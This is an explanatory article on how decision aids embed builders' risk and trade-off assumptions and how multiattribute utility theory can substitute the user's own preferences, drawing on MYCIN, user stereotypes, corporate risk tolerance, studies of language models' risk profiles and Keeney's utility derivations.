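# Replacing a decision aid's built-in risk assumptions with the user's own multiattribute utility

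## What a decision aid assumes about the person using it

A decision aid is a computer system that recommends an action to a person. Some decision aids are expert systems, which apply if-then rules supplied by specialists, and others run on language models. Most actions serve one goal at the expense of another, and few have certain results, so a recommendation depends on both information about the world and judgments about how much of one goal is worth giving up for another and how much risk is worth taking. In many decision aids, those judgments come from the builder (whoever makes the aid, including the experts whose rules it uses), and the user never sees them.

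Multiattribute utility theory offers a way to replace the builder's view with the user's. It is part of decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty. It represents a person's preferences as numbers when outcomes differ in several measurable ways, called attributes, such as cost, weight or years of life. The builder works out these numbers from the user's answers to a series of structured questions. The user is the person whose decision it is and whose preferences are at stake, who may not be the person at the keyboard. For example, when a physician consults a program about a sick child, the child and the parents live with the result.

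### The tetracycline rule

A much-discussed example is MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University began in 1972 to help physicians identify bacterial infections and choose drugs for them. The original version had about 200 expert rules. One rule, about the antibiotic tetracycline, reads: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule doesn't include a reason, and MYCIN couldn't provide one to a physician who asked, because it could only retrace which rules it had applied and toward which goal.

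*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) gives reasons that were missing from MYCIN's rules. GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from those rules, taught poorly because the justifications lay outside the rule base. Clancey supplied the justification for tetracycline. The drug binds in growing bone (chelation) and the teeth discolor, which is an undesirable change in the body, so the physician should not give the drug.

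Experts have good reason to leave such steps out, because the short rule is an efficient habit that works for ordinary cases. According to Clancey, the chemistry and social consequences of blackened teeth generally stay the same from one problem to the next, so a specialist gains nothing by working through them each time. Many physicians could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they had consciously taken.

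The links in the chain are of different kinds, however. A laboratory or clinic can check that the drug binds in bone and that the teeth then discolor. Calling the discoloration undesirable is a statement about what people want. The last link, from "undesirable" to "don't administer", also assumes that the discoloration is bad enough to outweigh the drug's benefit to the child. Almost everyone accepts that stained teeth are worse than unstained ones, and Clancey remarks that nobody feels compelled to ask why people don't want black teeth. But the rule also depends on how bad the staining is, which that agreement doesn't settle.

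Adding medical detail does not help. Clancey points out that the chain of reasons can be extended indefinitely, down to the theory of chemical bonding, and that any stopping point is arbitrary. Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1986), in *Using Decision Theory to Justify Heuristics*, located the difficulty at the other end of the chain, in the step that recommends an action. However finely an expert spells out the reasons, that step presupposes a preference that no medical fact supplies. The tetracycline rule is typical. Most of MYCIN's reasons for withholding an antibiotic involve an undesirable change in the body, such as nausea, diarrhea or sensitivity to light, and each raises the question of how much the change matters.

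### The rule as a decision

Bradshaw and Boose, two researchers who built tools for collecting expert knowledge, point out two possibilities that the rule leaves out. Tetracycline may be the only drug that works against the infection, or the chance of staining may be only 1 in 1,000. The rule gives the same advice in both cases, and it contains nothing a physician could use to work out whether the advice still holds.

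Langlotz and colleagues recast the rule as a choice between courses of treatment. They assigned probabilities to the possible results and utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is) to the outcomes, then used an automated tool to calculate and plot which choice was better. They wanted the analysis to show people who maintain a rule base when a rule is justified and when a change in circumstances would overturn it.

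A simplified version with invented figures shows how this works. Let tetracycline cure the infection with probability p, let the best alternative cure it with probability q, and let tetracycline stain the teeth with probability s. Score a cure without staining as 1 and a continuing infection without staining as 0, and suppose that staining takes an amount d off the score in either case. The average score is then p − s × d for tetracycline and q for the alternative, which does not stain. Tetracycline is the better choice whenever

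p − q > s × d.

The left side is the extra chance of a cure, and the right side is the chance of staining multiplied by d, how much the family minds it. A family with d = 0.1 would be barely willing to accept staining that was certain to happen in exchange for a cure that was ten percentage points more likely.

Suppose tetracycline cures 90 percent of such infections, the alternative cures 85 percent, and half the children treated with tetracycline end up with stained teeth. The two drugs are then equally good for a family with d = 0.1. Given the same medical facts, a family that cares little about staining (d = 0.02) should choose tetracycline, which has an average score of 0.89 against 0.85 for the alternative. A family that cares a good deal (d = 0.2) should choose the alternative, because tetracycline's score falls to 0.80.

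We can now answer both questions. If nothing but tetracycline works, q is 0 and the left side of the formula is 0.90, so the drug is the right choice for any family that considers staining less bad than an untreated infection. If the chance of staining is 1 in 1,000, refusing the drug makes sense only for someone who considers staining more than fifty times as bad as failing to cure the child. The rule is right when the alternative cures just as often, because p − q is then zero and anyone who minds staining at all should avoid tetracycline. The experts behind MYCIN may well have had this ordinary case in mind, and there is no need to ask the family anything in it. The family's preferences affect the choice only between these extremes, when one drug works somewhat better and the side effect is reasonably likely.

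A builder could try to repair the rule by permitting tetracycline when no other drug works or when staining is rare. But each exception needs a threshold. How rare staining must be depends on d and on how much better the drug works, so the new rules contain the same preference as the old one, spread over more places. The number of exceptions also grows with every combination of drug, infection and side effect.

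### Values in every expert system

Keeney (1988) argued in *Value-driven expert systems for decision support* that values are an inherent part of all decision processes, so every expert system intended for decision support contains them at least implicitly. A builder who does not state these values still includes some in the system.

Judging by MYCIN, it is hard in practice to keep a decision aid to the facts and leave the choice to its user, even in diagnosis. A program that only printed the probability of each infection would fall outside Keeney's claim, which concerns systems meant to support decisions. MYCIN's rules attach a number called a certainty factor to each conclusion. One rule states that if a patient with bacterial meningitis is receiving corticosteroids, and only circumstantial evidence is available, then the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4) or *Klebsiella* (0.2), among others.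 Henrion, Breese and Horvitz explain in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* that the certainty factor originally stood for the change in belief that the evidence produces, which is purely a matter of fact and inference. Clancey studied the rules as experts had actually written them and found that in causal rules the number generally combined this change in belief with how important it was to keep a diagnosis in mind when choosing treatment.

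A physician who reads "0.4" therefore cannot tell how much of it reflects how common *E. coli* is in such patients and how much reflects the danger of missing it. The second part is a judgment about harms and benefits, so someone who weighed the side effects of an extra antibiotic differently would have written a different number. The rule includes no instruction to adjust for this.

Keeney proposes stating the values explicitly. In his account, a builder can elicit them with the same general approach that knowledge engineers already use when they interview specialists and write down their rules. But the builder must still decide whom to ask, because only the family, not an expert on infections, is an authority on how much that family minds stained teeth.

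Decision-theoretic advice is also harder to explain than a short rule. Two years after their analysis of the MYCIN rule, Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988), in *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, reported that the difficulty of explaining such advice by computer without mathematical arguments was holding back its use in clinics. They did not consider the problem hopeless, since human decision analysts explain their decision trees intuitively, and they wrote a program to do something similar. Still, a physician can remember and check "don't give tetracycline to young children" much more easily than a table of probabilities and utilities.

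### Utility, certainty equivalents and risk attitude

The average score in the tetracycline example is an expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the user should prefer the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. A small gamble for money shows where the utilities come from.

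Risk attitude is how a person ranks an uncertain prospect against a sure outcome equal to its average. For example, a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an average payout of $50. Three people asked what sure sum would be as good as the toss might answer $40, $50 and $60. Each answer is that person's certainty equivalent for the toss. The person who answers $40 is risk-averse, because a sure amount below the average is as good to them as the toss. The person who answers $50 is risk-neutral and goes by averages alone. The person who answers $60 is risk-seeking and would turn down a sure $55 to keep the toss.

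The answers also fix points on a utility function. We can set the utility of $0 at 0 and the utility of $100 at 1; these values are arbitrary, like the numbers a temperature scale assigns to freezing and boiling. The expected utility of the toss is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The risk-averse person finds $40 as good as the toss, so $40 must also have a utility of 0.5 for that person. For the risk-neutral person, whose utility rises in a straight line, $40 has a utility of only 0.4.

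A decision aid can use a few such points to evaluate gambles that the user has never considered. Suppose the risk-averse person's answer to a further question gives $50 a utility of 0.6, and the choice is between the original toss and a 90 percent chance of $50. The second gamble has the lower average, $45 against $50, so the risk-neutral person should decline it. For the risk-averse person, its expected utility is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is higher than the toss's 0.5, so that person should take it. An aid that assumed everyone was risk-neutral would give this user the wrong advice even if its probabilities and arithmetic were correct.

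The word "should" in these sentences is prescriptive. Albert (1978), in *Decision Theory in Medicine*, separates descriptive theories, which concern how people behave, from prescriptive ones, which concern how they should behave. Expected utility is used here as a prescriptive theory. Henrion and colleagues describe it as a consequence of a few principles of consistency that many people, though not all, find compelling once they examine them. One such principle is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Unaided choices depart from the theory in regular ways, and Henrion and colleagues see this as a reason to use the theory as an aid, just as people's limited capacity for mental arithmetic is a reason to use calculators.

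### Facts, trade-offs and risk attitude

An expert rule can conceal facts, trade-offs between goals, and an attitude to risk. Separating these helps because they call for different sources. An expert is the right person to supply facts, such as how often a drug cures and how often it stains. Trade-offs can arise even when outcomes are certain. If one drug always clears an infection in five days and costs $200, and another always takes ten days and costs $20, the choice depends only on what avoiding five more days of illness is worth to the patient. The patient's attitude to risk can also matter when no trade-off is involved. Suppose two drugs cost the same, but one always takes ten days while the other takes either four or sixteen with equal chance. Both average ten days, so the choice depends only on how the patient feels about the gamble.

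In practice, the last two are often combined. The number d in the tetracycline example contains both, since the question used to set it asks a family to accept a certain harm in return for a better chance of a cure. A family might give a high figure because it strongly dislikes staining, or because it prefers not to take chances with the teeth or the infection. The combined number is enough for choosing between the two drugs, but it may not be enough for a new decision with different odds and outcomes.

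Henrion and colleagues call the general strategy "divide and conquer". It replaces a hard judgment about which action is best with simpler judgments about how likely each event is and how much each outcome matters, which the theory then combines. Their example is a patient with heart disease who may have bypass surgery. One part of the model contains the chances of a heart attack and of death from the operation, along with what an imaging test would reveal. A separate part contains a utility function over quality of life, years of life and cost, which expresses the individual patient's trade-offs and attitudes toward risk and time. Two patients with the same test results can therefore share the first part but have different utility functions, which a rule such as MYCIN's does not allow because it has no separate utility function to replace.

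People disagree about whether builders should replace a decision aid's built-in risk assumptions with the user's own utility function. Some hold that expert defaults are good enough for most people, perhaps with a few preset profiles for recognizable types of user. Others hold that the aid should work from a utility function elicited from the user, as one study tried with an expert system for car bumpers. A middle view is that the aid should ask only questions whose answers could change its recommendation.

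## The case for expert defaults and user profiles

A built-in default requires no effort from the user, whereas working out a utility function takes time and calls for judgments that few people have practiced. *Operationalizing approximate multiattribute utility functions for use in practice* (1994) describes the process as slow and conceptually difficult for the person answering. Many people who consult a decision aid are ill or in a hurry, and they may abandon a long interview before they get any advice.

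Defaults also draw on expert experience. Short expert rules like MYCIN's work in ordinary cases, and a builder can check such a rule against hundreds of past cases before anyone relies on it. Nobody has tested a utility function that a worried patient has just supplied. Outsiders can also inspect a written default when the advice goes wrong, whoever is responsible for the error.

If users are much alike, asking each of them about their preferences gains little. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, described an early program that adapted to its users, but considered a single built-in model of the typical user much more efficient for a uniform group of users. Even users who differ can share a default if their differences rarely change which option is best.

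### What a wrong risk attitude costs

For risk attitude, a builder can estimate this cost. A gamble's risk premium is its average payoff minus its certainty equivalent, so the person who valued the $100 coin toss at $40 had a risk premium of $10. Risk tolerance expresses in dollars how much risk a person or firm will accept. In *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, Smith (2004) gives a rough interpretation from the decision analyst Ronald Howard. Risk tolerance is approximately the amount at which a person is indifferent between refusing and taking a coin toss that wins that amount or loses half of it. A firm with a risk tolerance of $200 million would be just willing to risk losing $100 million for an equal chance of winning $200 million.

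For gambles that are small compared with the risk tolerance,

risk premium ≈ variance / (2 × risk tolerance),

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results spread around their average. Suppose this firm is considering a project with an average profit of $3 million and a standard deviation of $10 million. The variance is 100 (in millions of dollars squared), so the risk premium is 100/400, or $0.25 million, and the project is worth $2.75 million to the firm. If the true risk tolerance is only half as large, the premium rises to $0.5 million and the project is worth $2.5 million. The firm should go ahead in both cases, and the forecast of the profit is probably off by more than the difference.

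The premium grows with the square of the standard deviation, so this reassurance doesn't apply to large stakes. If the standard deviation were $100 million, the premium would be about $25 million, and halving the risk tolerance would add another $25 million.

A related argument concerns decisions in which the user can choose any amount of something. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (1973), von Winterfeldt and Edwards analyzed experiments that pay people for accurate responses and found that people could move quite far from the best response, or from the best cutoff between two responses, and lose very little money. Researchers call this a flat maximum, because expected value barely changes near its highest point. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards remarked that decision analysts had rediscovered it, with dismay, perhaps a dozen times.

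This helps a default only up to a point, as an invented example shows. An investor with a risk tolerance of $20,000 is deciding how much to put into a fund. Each dollar invested earns 6 cents more than a savings account on average, with a standard deviation of 20 cents. The best amount is $30,000, which is worth $900 to this investor: an average gain of $1,800 minus a risk premium of $900. A decision aid that assumed a risk tolerance of $16,000 would recommend $24,000, which is worth $864. An aid that assumed $10,000, half the true figure, would recommend $15,000, which is worth $675. But an aid that assumed $40,000, twice the true figure, would recommend $60,000. The risk premium would then equal the average gain, and the investor would do just as well to stay out. A default that is too cautious therefore costs the investor much less here than one that is too bold by the same factor.

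*The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) treats flatness as useful to builders. If several models perform almost equally well, a builder can pick the one that is cheapest to develop and requires the least from the user.

In *Approximating Risk Aversion in Decision Analysis Applications*, Kirkwood (2004) used a simulation study to determine when an analyst needs to know a person's risk attitude. For most analyses, he recommends repeating the analysis with an exponential utility function (one whose risk tolerance is the same at every level of wealth) and varying the risk tolerance. Often the same option is best at every value tried, so the analyst doesn't need to ask about the person's risk attitude. Suppose the firm above could sell its project for a sure $2 million. Keeping the project is better unless the risk premium exceeds $1 million, which happens only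 if the firm's risk tolerance is below $50 million. A builder who is confident that the firm's risk tolerance is higher than that can recommend keeping the project.

Kirkwood makes an exception for decisions in which the possible losses are at least as large as the possible gains, which may require a closer study of the person's utility function. His results apply to decisions with a single measure of value, such as profit, so they don't show that a builder can guess how a family weighs stained teeth against a better chance of a cure.

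### Rules of thumb for firms

Builders can choose from several default risk tolerances for a company. Howard suggested starting from one-sixth of the book value of the company's equity, which is the owners' stake as recorded in its accounts. *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion* (Bickel, 2006) gives the data behind this rule, which come from three oil and chemical companies. Their risk tolerances of $150 million, $1 billion and $2 billion were between 15 and 17 percent of book value. Howard's associates McNamee and Celona proposed using one-fifth of the company's market value instead. For an oil company's exploration unit, Walls and colleagues suggested one-quarter of the annual exploration budget.

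Bickel applied all three rules to ExxonMobil's 2005 figures. The table adds the risk premium each rule implies for two projects of different sizes, calculated with the formula above.

| Rule | Risk tolerance | Premium if standard deviation is $10 million | Premium if standard deviation is $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth of market value | $70.4 billion | $700 | $0.3 million |
| One-sixth of book value | $18.5 billion | $2,700 | $1.1 million |
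| One-quarter of exploration budget | $0.24 billion | $207,000 | $83 million |

The highest risk tolerance is about 290 times the lowest, yet the choice of rule makes a difference of only about $200,000 for the smaller project. For the larger project, it can change the decision. If that project's average profit is $50 million, the firm should accept it under the first two rules and reject it under the third. The budget rule was meant for a single unit, not the whole company, but the unit's managers may be using the decision aid.

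A default can also go out of date. Howard interviewed executives in the mid-1970s, when oil companies' market values had fallen below their book values and his rule roughly agreed with the market-value version. By 2006, ExxonMobil's market value was more than three times its book value, and the two rules gave very different results.

Smith thinks that the usual rules make large companies too cautious. He argues that managers have a duty to serve shareholders' interests. A shareholder with a risk tolerance of $20,000 who owns one-millionth of a company bears only one-millionth of its gains and losses, and would want the company to act as if its risk tolerance were $20 billion. Smith also notes that managers within one company often differ considerably in their attitudes to risk, so one may turn down an investment that another would accept. On this view, a decision aid would serve shareholders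 better by using a company-wide default than by eliciting each manager's risk attitude.

### Profiles from visible traits

A single default fails when users differ in ways that affect the choice. Rich (1983) argued in *Users are individuals* that users often vary too much for a model of one typical user to suffice. Profiles are a compromise in which the builder writes several sets of preferences and the decision aid picks one based on a few clues about the user.

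GRUNDY, the program Rich described in 1979, recommended novels. New users typed a few words describing themselves. A word the program recognized, or another clue such as a first name, activated one or more "stereotypes", Rich's term for profiles. Each stereotype held a set of traits, most with a value from −5 to 5 and a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. The one for sports fans had a value of 5 for thrills and −5 for romance. A general stereotype for any person supplied middling values with low ratings, which more specific information could easily override. When stereotypes had different values for a simple scale such as piety, GRUNDY averaged them, weighted by their confidence ratings, and lowered the rating of the result.

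The program also learned from rejections. One man had included "Jewish" in his description, and GRUNDY suggested a novel about a Catholic schoolgirl who almost becomes a nun. When he rejected it, the program asked him about its reasons for the suggestion one at a time, starting with those it was least confident in. His answers showed that he had no interest in the relationship between man and God, so the program corrected its model of him. Users' answers also changed the stereotypes. A conflicting answer moved the stereotype's value slightly toward the new information and lowered its rating, while a confirming answer raised the rating.

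Rich tested GRUNDY with 23 people. They thought they might like 102 of the 141 novels it chose using their profiles (72 percent), compared with 54 of 114 novels chosen at random (47 percent). This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of using profiles to choose books, because the program also used them to decide which features of a book to describe, whereas it described random features of the random books. Still, the gain is large given that each person had been asked for little more than a few adjectives.

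The same test included an atypical user, one whose preferences differ from the profile the aid applies. Ten people fit at least one stereotype that predicted an interest in the conflict between art and science, and nine of them had that interest. The tenth fit three such stereotypes (scientist, artist and contemplative person) but said on a questionnaire that he was definitely not interested. Collecting more traits of the same kind would not have helped, because everything GRUNDY had inferred about him predicted that he would be interested.

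Financial firms assign profiles more formally, with questionnaires. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026) summarizes one from the brokerage Charles Schwab, which publishes its scoring method. Two questions, about when the investor will need the money and how long it must last, produce a time score. Five others produce a risk score, covering the investor's knowledge, willingness to take risks, past and present investments, reaction to a loss and preferred range of outcomes. The two scores place the investor in a category such as "moderate" or "moderately aggressive". A firm can then offer everyone in a category the same model portfolio, a ready-made mix of stocks, bonds and cash.

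Adding up points in this way can misplace a user who has traits of two profiles. Suppose a retired stockbroker knows a great deal and has owned foreign shares, but would now sell everything after a fall in prices, while a beginner who has only ever held cash would buy more. Their answers could add up to the same middling score, and the firm would offer both a balanced portfolio that suits neither. This happens partly because the risk score counts knowledge and past investments, which are facts about a person rather than preferences. Human advisers face a similar complaint that they give dissimilar clients much the same portfolio.

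### Profiles from other people's utility functions

A builder can also start from preferences that earlier users have stated. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (1998) did this in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* for pregnant women deciding whether to have tests for Down's syndrome, which carry a risk of miscarriage. Their simplified model had 22 possible outcomes, and a full elicitation would have required each woman to rate every outcome on a scale from 0 (her own death) to 1 (a healthy baby after a healthy, fully informed pregnancy).

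The researchers took 55 complete utility functions from an existing database and grouped them by their effect on the decision. To compare two women, they calculated how much expected utility each would lose, by her own utility function, if she followed the plan that was best for the other, then averaged the two losses. Women with quite different utility functions could therefore belong to the same group if one plan served both well.

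Only four of the model's 18 sensible testing plans were best for any of the 55 utility functions, which strongly supports using profiles. One plan suited women who were relatively unworried about having a child with Down's syndrome, and another suited women who were very averse to it. The other two suited women who shared that aversion and also greatly feared losing a healthy fetus, and one of these was for women who put a very high value on knowing early. The program assigned a new user to a profile by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether she preferred one outcome to another or to a stated gamble. It needed at most six questions for a teenager and five for a 45-year-old.

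The result gives less support to profiles based on visible traits. The same four plans appeared in every age group, though in different proportions, so a builder who went by age alone would have given many women the wrong plan. The method did well because each woman was asked about her preferences, which makes it as much a shortened form of elicitation as a profile.

This approach also assumes that new users resemble the people in the database. Someone whose preferences lie outside all the profiles will still answer five or six questions and receive one of the stored plans, with no warning that it fits badly. Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on women held back from the same database, and even there the errors were larger for 45-year-olds than for younger groups. This is probably because Down's syndrome and miscarriage are both more likely at that age, so small differences in preference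 more often change which plan is best.

### Better profiles, and how far they can go

A defender of profiles can reply that these failures call for better profiles, which builders can produce in several ways. GRUNDY's stereotype for men initially had high values for suspense and fast plots. Both values fell considerably during the trial because the men who used the program were mostly intellectuals who also enjoyed philosophical novels and classics. Rich proposed that a program with enough records could find new groups of users and create stereotypes for them, though GRUNDY did not do this. Brajnik, Guida and Tasso (1990), in *User Modeling in Expert Man-Machine Interfaces*, combined stereotypes with a scheme for reclassifying users as the program gathered more information about them. Chajewska and colleagues found that using more than four clusters reduced the error, even though only four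 plans were ever best.

Adding clusters soon stops helping. In the prenatal study, errors rose again beyond a certain number of clusters, because the clusters had begun to fit peculiarities of the 55 women that did not carry over to new women. A rare kind of user may appear once in such a database or not at all. If the builder gave every user a separate cluster, finding the right one would amount to a full elicitation.

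Revising a shared profile mainly benefits the majority. Rich warned that if stereotypes change too quickly, a few atypical users can distort them for everyone, and if they change too slowly, the program serves many people badly before it improves. Even at the right speed, the profile moves toward what most of its users want. For example, a man who liked only fast thrillers would probably have received worse first suggestions from GRUNDY at the end of the trial than at the start.

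Correcting the model of one person avoids this problem, but it requires feedback. GRUNDY got feedback within seconds whenever someone turned down a novel, and a bad suggestion did almost no harm. But a pregnant woman decides about testing only once, so feedback on her decision comes too late to improve the advice she gets. An investor may discover how much a loss hurts only after the market has fallen and the portfolio has lost money.

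### Risk profiles in language models

Language models apply defaults too, although their builders may never have chosen them. Cho and colleagues had three models from 2024 answer the Schwab questionnaire 100 times each as "an individual investor". The average risk scores were 24.68 for GPT-4o, 20.00 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 19.68 for Llama 3.1, which put GPT-4o in the moderately aggressive category and the other two in the moderate one. Gemini's answers hardly varied, while GPT-4o's varied most. If advice follows these profiles, its implied risk attitude depends on which model the user consults and, with GPT-4o, varies between conversations.

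Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, found more agreement among six smaller open models. On a 13-question scale widely used in financial planning, all six scored between 22.7 and 27.8, which counts as average risk tolerance, and their scores were fairly stable over 20 repetitions. But when the researchers fitted utility functions to the models' choices between gambles, different functions fitted different models best. The best-fitting function predicted 94 percent of one model's choices but only 60 percent of another's, so for some models no standard utility function described the choices well.

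A user can try to replace the default with a short description. Cho and colleagues tested this by changing the opening line of the prompt and got the following average risk scores.

| Description of the investor | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 11.42 | 9.70 | 8.95 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.73 | 17.90 | 21.83 |
| Risk-seeking | 38.96 | 34.00 | 38.53 |
| In their 20s | 29.86 | 24.09 | 23.33 |
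| In their 50s | 19.87 | 21.05 | 15.20 |
| No investing experience | 9.64 | 9.00 | 5.15 |
| Professional investing experience | 26.78 | 26.04 | 24.09 |

The models responded sensibly to a direct statement of risk attitude, but they also drew strong conclusions from traits that don't determine it. All three gave an investor with no experience a lower score than one described as risk-averse. This is partly because the questionnaire awards points for knowledge and past investments. Even so, a beginner who is comfortable with risk but mentions only being a beginner could receive very cautious advice.

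Labels also give only rough control. Wang and colleagues concluded that prompts push a model in the right direction but don't set its risk attitude precisely. In their tests, a cautious prompt moved one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 22.72 to 15.92, and an aggressive prompt moved it to 44.60. Further training on choices generated from a chosen utility function gave steadier results. That method requires a utility function, which the researchers propose getting by surveying the person or company that will use the model.

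Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, compared the risk attitudes that language models inferred with those of real people. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, the age, gender, education, income and city of survey respondents in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing, and told the models to predict each person's choices between gambles. From the choices they estimated a coefficient r, which is 0 for a risk-neutral person and rises with risk aversion. GPT-4o overstated risk aversion in all four cities. In Sydney the average r was 0.420 for the real respondents, 1.387 for GPT-4o's predictions and 0.641 for o1-mini's. o1-mini was usually closer, but it understated risk aversion in Hong Kong.

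One of the Sydney gambles, which offered equal chances of 20 and 0.5 (an average of 10.25), shows the size of these gaps. Under the utility function that Song and colleagues used, its certainty equivalent is about 7.3 with the real average coefficient, 5.6 with o1-mini's and 1.7 with GPT-4o's. An adviser that relied on GPT-4o's estimate would recommend a sure 4 over the gamble to a typical respondent, who should prefer the gamble even to a sure 6.

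All the models in these three studies date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may score differently. Song and colleagues also found that the distribution of real risk attitudes had a different shape in different cities, sometimes with almost two separate peaks. The predicted attitudes had much the same single-peaked shape everywhere, which Song and colleagues call a "one-size-fits-all" risk attitude. Shifting the predicted average would not fix this. In a city with a cautious group and a bold group, a default set halfway between them would suit few people in either.

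## How multiattribute utility represents a user's trade-offs and risk attitude

A decision aid that uses the user's own utility function removes the need to guess which group the user belongs to, but it requires a utility value for every outcome that the user's options could produce. Multiattribute utility theory gives the conditions under which a few answers from the user are enough to calculate all of those values.

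The theory rests on a proof, published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, that anyone whose preferences among gambles follow a few rules ranks those gambles by expected utility. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) uses Ronald Howard's version of the rules. Under these rules, the user can list each option's possible outcomes with their probabilities, and can rank the outcomes from best to worst. Given a good, a middling and a bad outcome, the user can name a probability at which a gamble between the good and the bad one is as attractive as getting the middling one for sure. The user will accept that gamble in place of the middling outcome wherever the middling outcome appears. Of two gambles between the same two outcomes, the user prefers the one with the higher chance of the better outcome.

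If a patient swaps every outcome in this way for a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, each treatment reduces to a single probability of getting the best outcome. That probability is the treatment's expected utility, so a patient who accepts the rules should choose the treatment with the highest expected utility.

The argument works for any number of attributes, but each added attribute multiplies the number of possible outcomes. Five attributes with ten levels each make 100,000 combinations, too many for a user to give a probability for each. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, explain that analysts therefore build the function from single-attribute functions, which are much easier to elicit. This is valid only if the user's preferences meet certain independence conditions.

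### Three kinds of independence

Preferential independence concerns sure outcomes. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) defines a pair of attributes as preferentially independent if the user's preferences among combinations of the two don't depend on the levels of the other attributes. Someone looking for an apartment may accept $100 more in rent for a commute that is ten minutes shorter, whether the apartment has one bathroom or two. The condition fails if the third attribute is whether the train has free seats, because the person would pay more to avoid ten minutes of standing than ten minutes of sitting. Preferences over a single attribute can also depend on another attribute. In Abbas's example of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, the best thickness of peanut butter depends on the thickness of the jelly.

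An attribute is utility independent of the others if the user's preferences among gambles on that attribute alone don't depend on the levels of the others. A commuter who prefers a sure 30-minute commute to an equal chance of 20 or 45 minutes will probably prefer it whatever the rent. Utility independence is less likely to hold between money and health. Someone may be willing to risk their savings when healthy but not when they have years of nursing care to pay for. In one of Abbas's worked examples, a cancer patient is risk-neutral about money at the highest quality of life and risk-averse about it at every lower level.

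Keeney tested for utility independence by interviewing the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The two attributes were the percentage of requested blood that the hospital could not supply and the percentage of blood that passed its legal 21-day lifetime unused. The nurse had a liberal arts degree and no scientific training, but Keeney thought the interview went very smoothly. Each attribute was utility independent of the other in her preferences, though one person's answers show only that the condition can hold in practice.

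Additive independence is the most demanding of the three. *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation* (Gonzales and Perny, 2005) defines it to mean that the user cares only about the chances on each attribute taken separately, and not about which levels occur together. For example, an airline passenger might face a coin toss between getting both a good meal and a good film and getting neither, or a coin toss that decides which one of the two will be good. Both give a half chance of a good meal and a half chance of a good film, and many passengers would not care which toss they faced. The condition usually fails for a couple's two jobs. Most couples would much rather lose exactly one job than toss a coin between keeping both and losing both, because they could still pay the rent with one salary.

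A user who satisfies additive independence also satisfies the other two conditions. Utility independence implies preferential independence for the same attributes, since a sure outcome is a gamble with one possible result. To test utility independence, Abdellaoui and Gonzales recommend asking the user for the certainty equivalent of the same gamble at three evenly spaced levels of the other attribute. If the three answers agree within reasonable error, the analyst can accept the condition.

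### Deriving the two-attribute formula

If two attributes are each utility independent of the other, the utility function must take a particular form. In *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, Keeney (1971) derived this form by assuming that a person's risk aversion on each attribute does not depend on the level of the other.

Take a patient with an injured knee who cares about pain relief (x) and range of movement (y). Write x₀ and y₀ for the worst levels, and give the outcome with both at their worst a utility of 0 and the outcome with both at their best a utility of 1. Two utility functions that rank all gambles in the same way can differ only in their zero point and their unit. The patient's utility function for pain relief at any level of movement must therefore be a rescaled version of the one at the worst level of movement:

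U(x, y) = a(y) × U(x, y₀) + b(y).

When x is at its worst, the first term disappears, so b(y) is simply U(x₀, y). The same reasoning with the attributes exchanged gives a second expression for the same utility:

U(x, y) = c(x) × U(x₀, y) + U(x, y₀).

Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

(a(y) − 1) / U(x₀, y) = (c(x) − 1) / U(x, y₀).

The left side depends only on movement and the right side only on pain relief. They can be equal at every combination of levels only if both equal the same fixed number. That number is the master constant K, so a(y) = 1 + K × U(x₀, y). Putting this back into the first expression gives

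U(x, y) = U(x, y₀) + U(x₀, y) + K × U(x, y₀) × U(x₀, y).

It is convenient to put each attribute on its own scale, with u₁ and u₂ running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The scaling constant k₁ is then the utility of complete pain relief with the worst movement, and k₂ is the utility of full movement with the worst pain. The formula becomes

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + K k₁k₂ u₁u₂.

With both attributes at their best, U, u₁ and u₂ are all 1, which fixes K:

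K = (1 − k₁ − k₂) / (k₁k₂).

For a patient with k₁ = 0.3 and k₂ = 0.4, K is 0.3 / 0.12 = 2.5. The builder needs only two single-attribute curves and two constants from this patient, and gets them by asking a short series of questions about trade-offs and gambles.

If the constants sum to 1, K is 0 and the last term vanishes. In this additive case, utility is a weighted sum. Abdellaoui and Gonzales show that a builder who has already established utility independence in both directions can test for additivity with one comparison like the one given to the airline passenger. If the user is indifferent, K must be 0.

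### Three or more attributes

Multiplying the two-attribute formula by K and adding 1 turns it into a product:

1 + KU = (1 + K k₁u₁)(1 + K k₂u₂).

With more attributes, the product gains one factor, 1 + K kⱼuⱼ, for each attribute j. Setting every attribute to its best level gives the equation for K:

1 + K = (1 + K k₁)(1 + K k₂) … (1 + K kₙ).

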